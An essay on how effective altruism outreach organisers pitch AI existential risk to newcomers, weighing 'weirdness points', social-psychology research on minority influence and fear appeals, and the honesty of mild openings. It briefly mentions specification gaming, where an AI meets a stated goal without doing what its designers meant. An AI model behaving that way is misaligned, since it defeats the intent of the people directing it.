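# Public communication about AI risk and the "weirdness" problem in effective altruism outreach

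## The problem as outreach organisers describe it

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many of them think advanced artificial intelligence could lead to catastrophe, and some do outreach, running the student clubs, workshops and campaigns where newcomers first hear that idea. These organisers have long complained that newcomers stop listening or start to argue if the first thing they hear is that a machine cleverer than any human may wipe out humanity. People in the movement call this a problem of weirdness. Hurford's *You have a set amount of "weirdness points". Spend them wisely* sets out one version of it, in which listeners will accept only so much strangeness from a speaker, who should choose where to use it.

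### A poster in Rochester

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the student who ran the EA club at the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) described an attempt to publicise a discussion of AI safety. The poster was titled "A.I. Safety", with the line "A.I. could exceed human intelligence within decades. Will it be used for good?" underneath. Two new people joined the club because of it, which the organiser called far better than usual. The organiser did not give the phrasing all the credit, since RIT is a technical school.

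The writer was probably Mica White. Kross (2023), in *An A.I. Safety Presentation at RIT*, names White as the club's president in March 2023. If so, the poster dates from around then, well before public opinion on AI shifted in 2026.

AI is not an obvious subject for a club about doing good. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, Will MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, lists EA's current causes as global health and development, factory farming, AI safety, biological risks such as pandemics, and "meta" work on the movement itself. The argument for including AI starts from the possibility that companies will one day build a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds human ability at practically all mental tasks. Its builders would then face the problem of alignment, which the LessWrong forum's entry *AI* defines as ensuring that powerful AI systems are aligned with human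 values and interests. If they failed, a powerful enough system would pursue something they never intended, and people might be unable to stop it. This is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. A movement that ranks problems partly by how much is at stake will rank this one high, even if the chance of disaster is modest.

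Critics reply that the chance of an AI catastrophe is tiny and that the argument relies entirely on the size of the stakes, a kind of reasoning philosophers call Pascal's mugging. The EA Forum's reference entry *AI safety* answers with a survey of 700 machine learning researchers. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI on humanity would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", and 48% of respondents gave 10% or more. These are opinions, and "extremely bad" covers more than extinction, but the estimates are still far too high for the Pascal's mugging objection to work as stated. The case also doesn't need longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now. *EA can sound less weird, if we want it to* argues that an existential risk threatens people alive today, so organisers who appeal to the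 far future make their pitch stranger than it needs to be.

The Rochester organiser thought newcomers balk at this chain because they know its ending from science fiction films. Science fiction is full of ridiculous things, the organiser reasoned, and nobody would spend taxpayers' money on the ethics of Star Trek transporters. The organiser proposed starting instead from technology that exists. Machine learning systems already cause trouble and show what researchers call specification gaming, where a system meets the goal its designers wrote down without doing what they meant. The proposed pitch began, "AI is getting more powerful. It also makes a lot of mistakes." The organiser would then point out that people use AI more and more, and ask how we can make sure that it serves good ends and does not do terrible things by accident. In this version, the destruction of humanity is only the extreme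 example of something AI could do, and the problem would deserve a solution even if that never happened.

The organiser had doubts about the mild pitch too. Most people who work on AI safety came to it because they fear the end of civilisation, and they might not welcome colleagues who take that fear less seriously. The organiser could imagine the two groups fighting over how important their jobs are. A more basic doubt was that the mild pitch does not explain why AI should be an effective altruist cause at all, since many things make mistakes. AI is on MacAskill's list because of the extreme case, and the organiser conceded that somebody would have to explain it.

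The pitch and the poster also differ in a way the organiser did not mention. The pitch starts with today's mistakes, while the poster started with machines more intelligent than humans and left out only what might follow. The message that drew in the two new members therefore mentioned superhuman AI in its first sentence.

The post received one reply, from a volunteer who had been practising AI safety messaging and used a pitch much like the organiser's. The volunteer used simple, agreeable language and avoided opening with concepts people already had misconceptions about. The volunteer then made three points: AI has a lot of power and influence, large technology companies are pouring billions into making it much more capable, and we do not know how to ensure that so complex a machine respects human values and does no great harm. The volunteer agreed that this understates the danger from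 superintelligence, but held the concept back because putting it first and at the centre led laypeople to turn the conversation into "Will AI be smarter than me?" and provoked "a weird kind of adversarial defensiveness". In the volunteer's experience, it worked better to get people to agree first and bring in the stranger arguments afterwards.

By that rule the Rochester poster was a mistake. The third step of the volunteer's pitch is the alignment problem in everyday words, which the organiser's pitch leaves out. "We do not know how" is a more alarming claim than "it makes a lot of mistakes". The two pitches sound alike, but a listener could accept one without accepting the other.

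Other people in and around the movement have told similar stories. White and Kross gave a talk on AI safety to two or three dozen people at RIT's AI club and answered common objections. White thought it important to move step by step from what listeners already knew to the conclusion. He thought the talk went over well, especially with the club's leaders, and reported that someone later came to an EA meeting to ask about careers in the field. In *On presenting the case for AI risk*, an advocate who talks mostly to engineers describes leaving out existential risk and discussing the systems they work on instead. The advocate was puzzled that others had so much trouble getting people to care, but called the account anecdotal. People were still debating how to open the conversation in July 2026, when Michael Wilkinson posted *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* on the Forum.

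### Recruits, the public and lawmakers

Stories like these are hard to compare, because the people telling them want different things from their listeners.

Organisers of a student club hope that a few people will join, read, and perhaps choose a career based on what they learn, so they can succeed even if they bore or annoy most people who see their posters. *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (34th Street Magazine, April 2026) described the first general meeting of a revived EA club at the University of Pennsylvania. It presented the club's members as "determined to rescue humanity from artificial intelligence", so a student there would have found it hard to join without encountering the strange claim that AI threatens humanity. Some recruits now encounter that claim without going through EA at all. MacAskill reports that AI safety groups are often displacing EA groups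 on university campuses.

Outreach to the general public has a broader and shallower aim. *Get Involved*, a guide for local outreach volunteers, says they need not believe in existential risk themselves or "win" that argument with anyone. Their role is to raise awareness, help people form views at their own pace, and collect the questions people really ask so that the messages improve. This makes sense for an organiser who wants voters to have heard of the issue, but it would be an odd way to look for future alignment researchers.

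Lawmakers are different because they can do something useful without accepting much of the argument. In *Yanni Kyriacos's Shortform*, Kyriacos describes getting a meeting with Australia's Assistant Minister for Defence after sending a single email. Kyriacos asked him to write to the minister in charge of AI in support of an AI safety institute, and he agreed, which didn't require him to have a view on superintelligence. In the United States, another advocate, Akash, had some 50 to 70 meetings about AI risks with congressional staffers in May and June 2023.

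The audiences also affect one another, because politicians respond to what they think their constituents want, as Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* points out. A message to the public is therefore indirectly a message to politicians. People in AI safety have worried that talking about ordinary concerns such as lost jobs, cyberattacks and mass surveillance will push existential risk out of legislation. Transformer puts the opposite case, that these concerns may lead people to take an interest in existential risk. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told the publication that these are what people feel now, but that this "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films. Either view could be right for one audience and wrong for another. A bill can address surveillance without mentioning extinction, but a student who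 attends a meeting because of concerns about surveillance may come back for a second one.

### Five claims in one

The volunteer's advice contains at least five claims, and some could be true while others are false.

1. **Opening with superintelligence provokes a defensive reaction.** "Defensive" here means that listeners reject the message, avoid it or argue with it because it feels threatening, before they have weighed the evidence. From the outside this is hard to tell apart from honest disagreement. It can also look like confusion. In *How I failed to form views on AI safety*, Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen, a data scientist, recalls a conversation in 2022 at a local EA career club, where a friend took her to be saying that AI would destroy humanity within decades and that nothing could be done. She thought no such thing but could not explain what she did think, and the next day she still felt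 "weird" about it. Everyone present was already in EA, and nobody seems to have been defending themselves against anything.

2. **A milder opening avoids the reaction.** This does not follow from the first claim. Someone who bristles at superintelligence may also bristle at an attack on technology companies, or may simply find software errors dull. To check it, one would have to give comparable people different openings and see how each group responds.

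3. **Agreement won early carries over to the stranger claim.** The volunteer's whole order of presentation depends on this. A listener who has said yes three times may be readier to say yes again. But the listener may also feel tricked when extinction finally comes up, or may go home believing that AI safety is about fixing buggy software. Only an organiser who follows the same people through to the strange part can find out, and neither the Rochester post nor the reply records what happened when anyone got there.

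4. **Plain wording helps, apart from any change of content.** Both pitches use shorter words, and both also make a smaller claim, so nobody can tell from them which change did the good. One commenter on the EA Forum has argued that jargon is mostly beside the point. The sentence "an AI system may deliberately kill all the humans" contains no jargon and still sounds weird. Technical language can even make the idea easier to swallow, because a listener who hears about "goals that we don't want" may take the speaker to mean biased software. In *The Best Lay Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay* (the "Yud" is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk) there is a related warning, that simplifying and shortening the text of an argument can be a trap. That warning, too, comes from instinct and conversation, without rigorous message tests.

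5. **The milder version leaves out nothing that matters.** Here the organiser and the volunteer both had reservations about their own pitches. Whether an omission matters depends partly on the audience: a minister deciding whether to write a letter can do without the theory of superintelligence, but a student deciding on a career cannot. It also depends on what a speaker owes a listener, which no experiment will settle. MacAskill objects to what he calls a "PR mentality" in EA, the habit of asking what is good for the movement's brand before asking which ideas are true and important. An experiment could still establish something narrower, such as whether people who have heard the mild pitch can say afterwards what the speaker is most afraid of.

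The Rochester case tests none of the five. Two people joined a club at a technical university after seeing one poster, and there was no second poster for comparison. The poster did not use the pitch the post recommends, and it broke the volunteer's rule. The volunteer does not say how many conversations there were, how many turned adversarial, or how many would have done so anyway. Someone who has had a few dozen arguments about whether AI will be smarter than them may well have noticed something real, which is a good reason to run the comparison. The club would have learned more from even a simple one, with two versions of the poster, a coin toss to decide which went up in each building, and a question at the door about where people had seen it.

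## Whether strangeness uses up an audience's goodwill

Peter Hurford, who now writes as Peter Wildeford, posted the essay that gave weirdness points their usual definition on 27 November 2014, after hearing the idea many times and failing to find a post that defined it. The essay is more tentative than the phrase "set amount" in its title suggests. Hurford thought the evidence was strong enough to be worth considering, but not much stronger than that.

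Hurford starts by praising weirdness, since the people who fought slavery and widened women's place in society held views their neighbours found strange. But Hurford also gives three reasons why strangeness makes a speaker less persuasive. People tend to disbelieve whatever sounds absurd, even when the evidence for it is good. They also take their cue from others, few of whom believe a strange idea. And because of the halo effect, in which one trait affects a person's whole reputation, a speaker who seems odd in one way seems odd in every way. Hurford adds that the halo effect can also help: if a speaker is normal in most respects, a single strange belief will look more normal. Someone who urges friends to give away half their income, go vegan, have their bodies frozen after death and demand open borders will meet a lot of resistance, but Hurford guesses that they would do much better by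 picking one of these and pushing it.

Of these reasons, only the halo effect supports a budget, because a budget requires one claim to affect how the audience judges another. If absurdity were the only problem, the audience would judge each claim separately, and a speaker could lose an argument about open borders without damaging the case on AI. A *set* budget also requires a fixed total, and nothing in the essay shows that the total is fixed. Commenters soon objected. One pointed out that speakers can be as weird as they like, but that people pay less attention to them the weirder they get. Hurford took most of the criticism as refinement, limited the thesis to advocacy, and agreed that a speaker can earn points as well as spend them.

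### How a speaker earns credit

Another commenter told Hurford that social psychologists already had a name for this. In *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, Edwin Hollander (1958) wanted to explain why leaders seem both to uphold a group's norms and to change them. He argued that they do these things at different times. A new member who does what the group expects, and is good at what the group does, builds up favourable impressions among the other members. Hollander called the total "idiosyncrasy credit" and defined it by how far it lets someone depart from the group's expectations before the others punish them.

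People earn credit in a group by being competent at its main activity, and also through unrelated qualities such as being good company or having high standing elsewhere. Recent deviation reduces that credit, and serious or frequent deviation reduces it faster. When it reaches zero, the others no longer regard the person as a member. Each person has a separate balance in every group they belong to. Hollander put no numbers on any of this and reported no experiment of his own, and he granted that a single balance shared by everyone in the group is only an approximation.

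Suppose a student has kept a debating society's accounts for a year and holds two unusual views: that a superintelligent machine may kill everyone, and that people should spend money on the welfare of wild insects. Say she has ten units of credit with the members and arguing for either view uses up six (the numbers are invented). She can argue for one and have four units left. If she argues for both on the same evening, she runs out of credit, and the members start to treat her as a crank on both subjects. The second view might even use up eight units, because Hollander thought the same deviation loses a marginal member more credit than a respected one, and the first view would already have lowered her standing. She could instead bring up AI in October, rebuild her credit by keeping the accounts well over the winter, and bring up insects in the spring. A first-year who joined last week has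 perhaps two units, too few to argue for either view. In an insect welfare club, arguing for the insect view would use up no credit.

Much outreach doesn't fit this picture well. Hollander had in mind people who meet face to face and watch one another over time, whereas someone reading a poster has no history with the person who put it up. A stranger's only credit comes from things like a tidy appearance or a respected institution's name. Hurford advised advocates to "clean up and look good", and one commenter found that people were more receptive to strange ideas once he or she had learned to dress well.

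*Status Change and the Presentation of Minority Perspectives* (Youngreen, 2010) reports a laboratory experiment on problem-solving groups in which people lost status for voicing a minority view only if their status was high to begin with. Low-status members who did so gained relative status, which Youngreen had not expected. This suggests that low-status members should speak up and high-status members should be careful, roughly the reverse of what Hollander's account implies. Perhaps people with little standing have little to lose and benefit from being noticed. However, a member can gain status without convincing anybody.

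Hurford's commenters also suggested that strangeness may earn goodwill from some listeners. A person who has learned one true and surprising thing from a speaker may come back for more. One commenter argued that effective altruism's most valuable early contributors judged ideas by their content, and that an effort to seem normal would do nothing to attract such people. Another pointed out that vegans make vegetarians look moderate, in which case one advocate's strangeness increases the audience's goodwill toward another. A third thought "weird" combined several complaints, since an audience may find a speaker unserious, untrustworthy or unrealistic. A suit might make a speaker seem more serious, but it won't make a demand more realistic.

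Hurford thought this last analysis might be good enough to replace the original. By 2022 Hurford had largely changed position, writing that people had taken the 2014 post more seriously than intended and that a movement with real credibility could "keep EA weird". The post had suggested leaving AI risk to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a specialist organisation, and not saying much about it at the careers advice group 80,000 Hours. In 2022 Hurford listed AI risk among the neglected ideas that weirdness had brought to attention.

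### A minority that doesn't conform first

The social psychologist Serge Moscovici doubted that dissenters have to conform before others will listen to them. A minority lacks numbers, status and power, so it can't make the majority depend on it. He thought it could still influence others by how it behaved, above all by holding to one position until they concluded that it was confident and wouldn't give way.

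Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux (1969), in *Influence of a Consistent Minority*, tested this on women studying liberal arts, law and social science. Each group had four real participants and two confederates secretly working for the experimenters. The group looked at 36 blue slides of varying brightness, and each person said aloud what colour she saw. In 32 groups the confederates called every slide green. In another 11 they said green 24 times and blue 12 times, in random order.

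*Active Minorities and Social Influence* (Russ, 1987) reports that real participants answered "green" 8.42% of the time when the confederates were consistent, 1.25% when they were inconsistent, and 0.25% in control groups without confederates. So a consistent minority changed about one answer in twelve, far more than an inconsistent one. The effect also varied between groups. Participants gave four or more green answers in only 14 of the 32 groups, so dissenters who behaved in exactly the same way in different groups could reach quite different conclusions about whether their approach works.

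Afterwards, people from ten of the groups took what they thought was an unrelated test, writing down in private whether each disc in a series was blue or green. Russ reports that 37 of these 40 people called blue discs green more often than the controls did. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) later recalled that people who had not shifted in public were even more likely to shift in private than those who had. If that holds outside the laboratory, an organiser can't judge a conversation by whether it ended in agreement, because someone who argued throughout may have changed their view more than someone who agreed aloud.

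The confederates in the experiment had some credit when they influenced the participants. Everyone in the room had taken a colour vision test together before the slides, partly so that participants could not blame the green answers on bad eyesight. The confederates had therefore shown that they were competent to judge, which is one of Hollander's two sources of credit, though they had not earned any from the other, conformity. An advocate who tells strangers that AI may kill them usually has no such test to pass in front of them.

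Later experiments complicated the lesson about consistency. Russ describes one by Nemeth, Swedlund and Kanki in which confederates who called slides "green" or "green-blue" depending on their brightness had more influence than confederates who always said "green". Those who always said "green-blue", a milder claim, had about as much influence as those who varied their answers. Macmillan's *Minority Influence*, a section of a psychology textbook, concludes that dissenters should be consistent but not rigid, or others will dismiss them as quacks.

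That result favours a moderate claim, but Russ's own experiment gives it only partial support. She had mock juries decide how much money to award in a negligence case, with one dissenting confederate in each. When the jury had to be unanimous, a dissenter whose figure was close to the others' had the most influence. When a majority could decide, the close dissenter had less influence than one with a more extreme figure. Passers-by at a student fair can walk on without reaching agreement with the organiser, so they are more like the juries that could ignore their dissenter. One master's thesis about sums of money can't settle how to talk about extinction, but it does count against assuming that a milder claim is always more persuasive.

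An earlier study with the same case shows how unpopular a dissenter can become. Nemeth and Wachtler had a confederate argue for $3,000 when the other jurors' first figures averaged $14,670. Russ reports that the jurors were abusive, and that one offered to break the confederate's leg to demonstrate what the injury was like. The confederate still moved the jury, but only when he had chosen the seat at the head of the table.

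This helps to reconcile Hollander with Moscovici. Hollander mostly measured how an individual fares in a group, while Moscovici mostly measured whether the group's judgements changed, and a speaker can become disliked and still be persuasive. Credit should matter most to someone who needs to keep a place in a lasting group, such as a student who will see the same people every week or an official who wants to be asked back, and consistency to someone who has no such place to lose and many chances to repeat the message. Neither theory applies well to a single poster, like the one in Rochester, because nobody has given its author any credit or can tell from one sentence whether the author is consistent.

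A minority's influence also depends on the subject. Macmillan describes a study in which a minority influenced Italian students less when they were asked which country Italy imports most of its oil from than when they were asked which country it should import most of its oil from. People trust the majority on facts. By that logic, an advocate might do better with "governments should make companies show that their systems are safe" than with "AI may wipe us out". But the second claim is a forecast, not a fact that anyone can look up, and the study doesn't show how people would treat forecasts.

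How strange an idea seems also depends on how many people hold it. Latane and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, proposed that the influence of both majorities and minorities depends on the product of their strength, closeness and number, with each additional person adding less than the one before. In a field experiment they describe, 1,008 people at Ohio State University signed "yes" or "no" to questions about local newspapers on sheets that already bore signatures. The effect of those signatures grew roughly as the cube root of their number, so eight had about twice the effect of one. If AI risk works similarly, the second and third people a newcomer hears about it from add a good deal of influence, while the thirtieth adds almost none.

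### What to leave out

If strangeness does use up an audience's goodwill, an organiser has to decide which part of the case to drop or put off. *EA can sound less weird, if we want it to* recommends starting with the claim that is easiest to defend. On AI, that means first describing less severe failures, where a system does what someone asked in a way nobody wanted, and only then adding that the result could be as bad as a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything it can reach into them, including people. The post gives similar advice about insects, since audiences should be more receptive to talk of inhumane pesticides than to a plan to improve the lives of insects in the wild.

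The post goes further and suggests that a general audience may never need to hear about paperclip maximisers, on the grounds that whatever prevents the small failures would also prevent the large one. Better ways of telling a machine what we want would help in both cases. But people normally notice small failures and fix them afterwards, which doesn't work for a failure that leaves nobody to fix it. A listener who knows only about the small failures could reasonably conclude that testing products and responding to complaints are enough.

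Some people on the Effective Altruism Forum report that they dismissed AI risk because they first heard about it through the paperclip maximiser. The example is meant to show that a machine can be dangerous without malice, and the silly goal is part of the point, but a newcomer may notice only the silliness. Their experience may be more a reason to drop the example than to stop talking about extinction, since an organiser could still say that AI might kill everyone without mentioning paperclips.

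Jargon makes a claim hard to understand, which is a separate problem from the strangeness that makes it hard to believe. The Forum commenter with the jargon-free sentence about killing all the humans had seen this difference. Fixing one problem can make the other worse, so an organiser who counts objections may think the plain version of a talk did worse, even if it was the first version anyone understood.

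In 2022, Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, proposed removing the moral philosophy from introductions to effective altruism and keeping human extinction. He argued that people can accept most of the movement's practical conclusions without a theory about the value of future generations, as long as they believe either that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in their lifetime or that biological risks have at least a 0.1% chance. Nanda called these "really weird claims" and thought newcomers were right to be sceptical of them. He wanted to cut the rest because each additional step in an argument can lose more people. If one listener in five gave up at each disputed step, a four-step argument would keep 41% of the audience and a two-step argument would keep 64%.

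This is closer to Hurford's original advice than it looks. Nanda argues for the one strange claim he most wants people to accept and leaves out those he can do without. He was also thinking of a conversation of ten minutes or more with an interested listener, which fits a possible recruit better than someone passing a poster. Commenters on the Forum pointed out other gaps. A 1% risk is a reason to act only if someone has a plan that would lower it, and one commenter noted that many people in the field think careless work makes the danger worse. Nanda conceded the point about plans. The same commenter observed that people who already work on factory farming will answer that their problem is important and neglected too, and comparing the two problems brings back some of the moral philosophy that Nanda had left out.

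The advice to begin mildly doesn't automatically follow from weirdness points either. Hurford recommended the foot-in-the-door technique, in which a small request comes before a bigger one, but also the door-in-the-face technique, in which an outsized request comes before a smaller one. Hurford's examples of both were about how much to donate, and they don't show that believing a modest claim prepares people to believe an extreme one.

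### Honesty and hidden agendas

*EA can sound less weird, if we want it to* also warns against the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and then carries on as though they had defended the bold one. The post recommends starting with the modest claim, which avoids the retreat. But an organiser who gets someone to agree that software makes mistakes, and then treats that as agreement about extinction, makes much the same error in the other direction. An honest organiser would say that the claim about extinction needs its own argument, and then give that argument.

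Comments under Hurford's essay show how far some people would take staged disclosure. One person advised being only a little weird in public and much weirder once you have someone's confidence, because by then "they can't just write you off". Another, discussing how to fight corruption in poor countries, recommended that advocates show businesses how they would gain from democracy and transparency, with "no need to even mention what you want". This is in a sense a hidden agenda, but if the advocate is right about the economics, the businesses get what they were promised, and the advocate's motive makes little difference to whether they should accept.

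A reading group on "reliable software" is harder to defend if its organisers hope members will spend their careers preventing human extinction. The organisers are asking members for their time, and later perhaps their choice of job, for a reason they haven't disclosed. So one useful test is whether the missing information would change the listener's answer to the speaker's request. It probably wouldn't change a minister's answer about a safety institute, but it could well change a student's choice of career.

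Someone who planned to bring up extinction next week can discuss it today if a listener asks, but laughing off the question is the start of deception. Nanda's pitch understates the risk without deceiving anyone. He asks people to accept a chance of at least 1%, which is all his argument needs, and says in the same post that his own estimate was probably 10–20%.

Defenders of mild openings usually reply that every explanation has to start somewhere and no one is obliged to begin with their most alarming belief. I think this works for an organiser who cares about the harms in the opening, but not for one who privately finds biased software trivial and mentions it only to draw people in. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argues for stating the danger outright. An alarming pitch can also mislead. Some of Nanda's critics complained that one built wholly on extinction would misdescribe a movement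 in which many people work on poverty or animal welfare.

Softening the message may also distort the advocate's own thinking. One of Hurford's critics did not object to better clothes but worried about people who adjust their *beliefs* to make them more palatable and lose track of what is true. An organiser who gives the mild talk fifty times may come to believe it is the whole case.

Honesty may also help with persuasion. In *Behavioral Style Preferences of Minority and Majority Members Who Anticipate Group Interaction*, Van Hiel and Mervielde found that people expecting to join a group discussion rated honesty, consistency, assertiveness and competence as effective for a minority, and put more stress on agreeableness for a majority. The study measured what people expected to work rather than what did, but its results fit the colour experiment, where confederates who wavered between green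 and blue lost nearly all their influence. A mild opening need not be inconsistent. An organiser can say that today's systems make small mistakes and that a far more powerful one could make a fatal mistake, and the two statements support each other. An organiser who tells newcomers in September that this isn't about killer robots, and in November that it is about human extinction, will find the change harder to explain.

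## Why people may react defensively to superintelligence

Hurford and Hollander focused on the speaker's standing and said less about what the listener thinks and feels. The volunteer who replied to the Rochester post described defensiveness, which could cover several different responses. A listener who argues about superintelligence may feel belittled, pushed or frightened, or may just find the claim implausible. Each of these reactions would call for a different way to open the conversation.

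Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, want a public movement for AI regulation and argue that talk of extinction will not build one. They propose three psychological barriers: people avoid reminders of death, have a poor feel for exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. Existential risk came last in their message test, but the ranking can't show why, so the barriers need separate evidence. Other explanations are possible, including the one the volunteer's story suggests.

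### Feeling belittled or pushed

The volunteer's listeners fell back on the question "Will AI be smarter than me?", which sounds like a reaction to a threatened self-image. If so, people who take pride in their intelligence should react most defensively, and saying "AI may become very powerful" should provoke less defensiveness than saying "AI may become smarter than you".

*Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) examined this kind of threat in a different setting, where AI offers help. Participants read a scenario in which they either asked for help or got it unasked, from a colleague or from ChatGPT. They then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence". The study tested whether unasked help felt more threatening, and whether this made people less willing to accept it. But being outdone by a superintelligence may be much easier to take, because it would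 outdo everybody, including Nobel laureates, whereas unasked help suggests that you in particular are falling short.

The volunteer's listeners may have disputed the claim that AI will become smarter than people because it looked like the weakest premise of the argument, not because they felt defensive. The Rochester poster made the same comparison and still drew in two new members, though two people are not much evidence.

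The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people who believe they are free to do or think something become motivated to restore that freedom when somebody threatens it. This response, called reactance, may lead them to do the opposite of what the speaker wants. A claim about superintelligence doesn't restrict anyone's freedom, but an organiser who tells a student that any decent person would now change career threatens the student's freedom to choose. Brehm's theory therefore predicts that demands will provoke resistance, whether they come with an extreme claim or a mild one.

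A mild opening may also provoke reactance if listeners notice that the speaker wants their agreement to use later in the argument. The communication researcher Kim Witte equates reactance to a risk message with feeling manipulated. Listeners may agree easily at first but withdraw their agreement once they see what it was for.

### Fear without anything to do about it

Witte developed the extended parallel process model to explain why a frightening message moves some people to act and makes others stop listening. In *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, Witte (1995) describes the model as two appraisals and a comparison.

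1. **The listener judges the threat.** How bad would it be, and how likely is it to happen to me? If it seems trivial or irrelevant, the listener loses interest and the process stops.
2. **The listener judges efficacy.** Would the recommended action work, and could I carry it out? If the message doesn't cover this, people fall back on what they already believe.
3. **The listener weighs the two.** As long as efficacy seems greater than the threat, people try to control the danger. Someone worried about skin cancer buys sunscreen. Once the threat seems greater, they try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them.

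Witte calls the point where the threat exceeds efficacy the critical point. People who think nothing will work reach it immediately, while people who are confident in the remedy never reach it, however serious the threat. By this theory, "a superintelligent machine may kill everyone" is a bad opening if the speaker stops there, because the harm is total, nobody is exempt and the listener can't do anything about it. The friend in *How I failed to form views on AI safety* heard roughly that message, although Hyvärinen did not intend it.

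An advocate who followed the model would keep the danger in the message, without playing it down, and add a believable response. After the Chernobyl accident, European authorities tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. Witte cites a poll near two French nuclear power stations in which an average of 11% wanted information about accident risks, while 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public if an accident happened.

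A mild message can fail to convince people that they are at risk. In 1988 American officials urged people in 80 million households to test their homes for radon, a gas that causes lung cancer. Tests were simple and cheap, but few people responded because they did not think radon threatened them. An organiser who opens with "AI makes a lot of mistakes" may likewise find that listeners agree but do nothing.

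The model fits AI imperfectly because no equivalent of sunscreen will protect one person from superintelligence. Efficacy here mostly means believing that governments or companies can reduce the danger and that one's own voice or work would help. Failure is also hard to define, since Witte's examples of fear control include angry protests by people living near a nuclear reactor, which a campaigner against the reactor would consider a success.

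*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* summarises an experiment by Johanna, then a master's student at Oxford, who randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk. One article covered only the dangers, one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. Going by Witte's model, the first article should have produced the most denial. Instead it raised perceived risk the most, and its readers were more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information and talk about the subject.

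Those were only intentions, but people who are avoiding a subject do not usually plan to read more about it. Readers did find the frightening article less credible, which could be a mild form of denial or a sensible response to a one-sided text. The hopeful article made people think regulation would work better, which helped explain their support for it. Johanna urged caution because she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. A commenter pointed out that with only one article per emotion, something else about the articles could have caused the differences.

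### Reminders of death

Trippenbach and colleagues base their first barrier on terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg and others introduced in 1986. According to the theory, people control the anxiety of knowing they will die through self-esteem and a cultural worldview that gives life meaning, and they hold on to these more tightly when reminded of death. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" will get people's attention but that most will then dismiss it. They suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with it.

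The classic experiments test whether people who have thought about death become more attached to their country or culture, not whether they reject a warning. Someone whose worldview includes distrust of technology companies, or a duty to protect children, might defend it by accepting the warning. Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, in *Do salient social norms moderate mortality salience effects*, combined 64 results and found that the effect of death reminders depended on which social norm people had in mind. They also found signs that selective publication or flexible analysis had inflated the results.

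The basic effect has a poor replication record. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) describes an attempt by 21 American labs, with more than 2,200 participants, to repeat a well-known 1994 study by Greenberg and colleagues. In the original, Americans who had thought about their own death more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one. About half the labs, chosen at random, followed a procedure developed with advice from the original researchers. The others designed their own from the published description. Neither group reproduced the effect. The final estimate was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17, so the data fit either no effect or a small one.

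Defenders of the theory had two answers. The study ran from September 2016 to May 2017, around Donald Trump's election, and at least one original author had said in advance that they would not run it at that time. Klein and colleagues accepted that the effect might appear only in certain political climates. Then Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski pointed out that the study's registered plan called for at least 40 people in each condition. They excluded the labs that fell short and found a significant effect.

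Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, reanalysed the data under 45 different rules for whom to include. The evidence favoured no effect under 43 of them. The other two used less than half the data and favoured an effect by odds of only 1.5 and 1.7 to one. Chatard and colleagues had found a real departure from the plan, but correcting it did not produce strong evidence for the effect. The selections they preferred were too small to settle the matter, and the strictest kept just 225 people.

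*Not so terrifying after all* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reports further failed replications. However, *Registered Replication Report* (Rife, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) successfully replicated an earlier step in the theory, with more than 3,400 people in 11 countries. Participants who had written about their own death were more likely to complete "COFF_ _" as "coffin", for example, than participants who had written about dental pain. This shows that a message can make people think of death, but the study did not test whether doing so makes them defensive.

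*Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), Chen and colleagues' review of at least 643 studies, concludes that some of the studies reflect real effects but that many individual results may be spurious. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) is harsher about the same evidence, finding no credible support for terror management theory in the whole literature, with the possible exception of 15 unusually strong results. Even the more favorable conclusion is too weak to support the claim that most people will dismiss a warning because it mentions death.

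Trippenbach and colleagues also found that the public took great interest in news stories linking a teenager's suicide to conversations with a chatbot, and that searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. This counts against their first barrier, because if reminders of death drove people away, these stories should have done so too.

An audience at Harvard was receptive to a talk about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of existential risk, if AI development went ahead unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70% after the talk and a two-sided conversation. People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more. The attendees had chosen to come and were already far more worried than most newcomers would be, so they aren't representative of passers-by.

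People may still dislike talking about death for ordinary reasons. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research on cancer care, where people avoid the subject even with those they love and trust. An organiser could therefore guess that extinction is a poor topic for casual conversation without relying on terror management theory.

### A danger that is hard to picture

The second barrier is that people tend to underestimate exponential growth. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year. After ten years it reaches 1,024, but someone who saw it go from 1 to 2 and expected it to keep growing by one a year would predict 11. Experiments have found this kind of error even among highly educated people who know about the bias. Trippenbach and colleagues think this bias makes recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, hard to take seriously, so that scenarios of rapid progress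 feel unrealistic.

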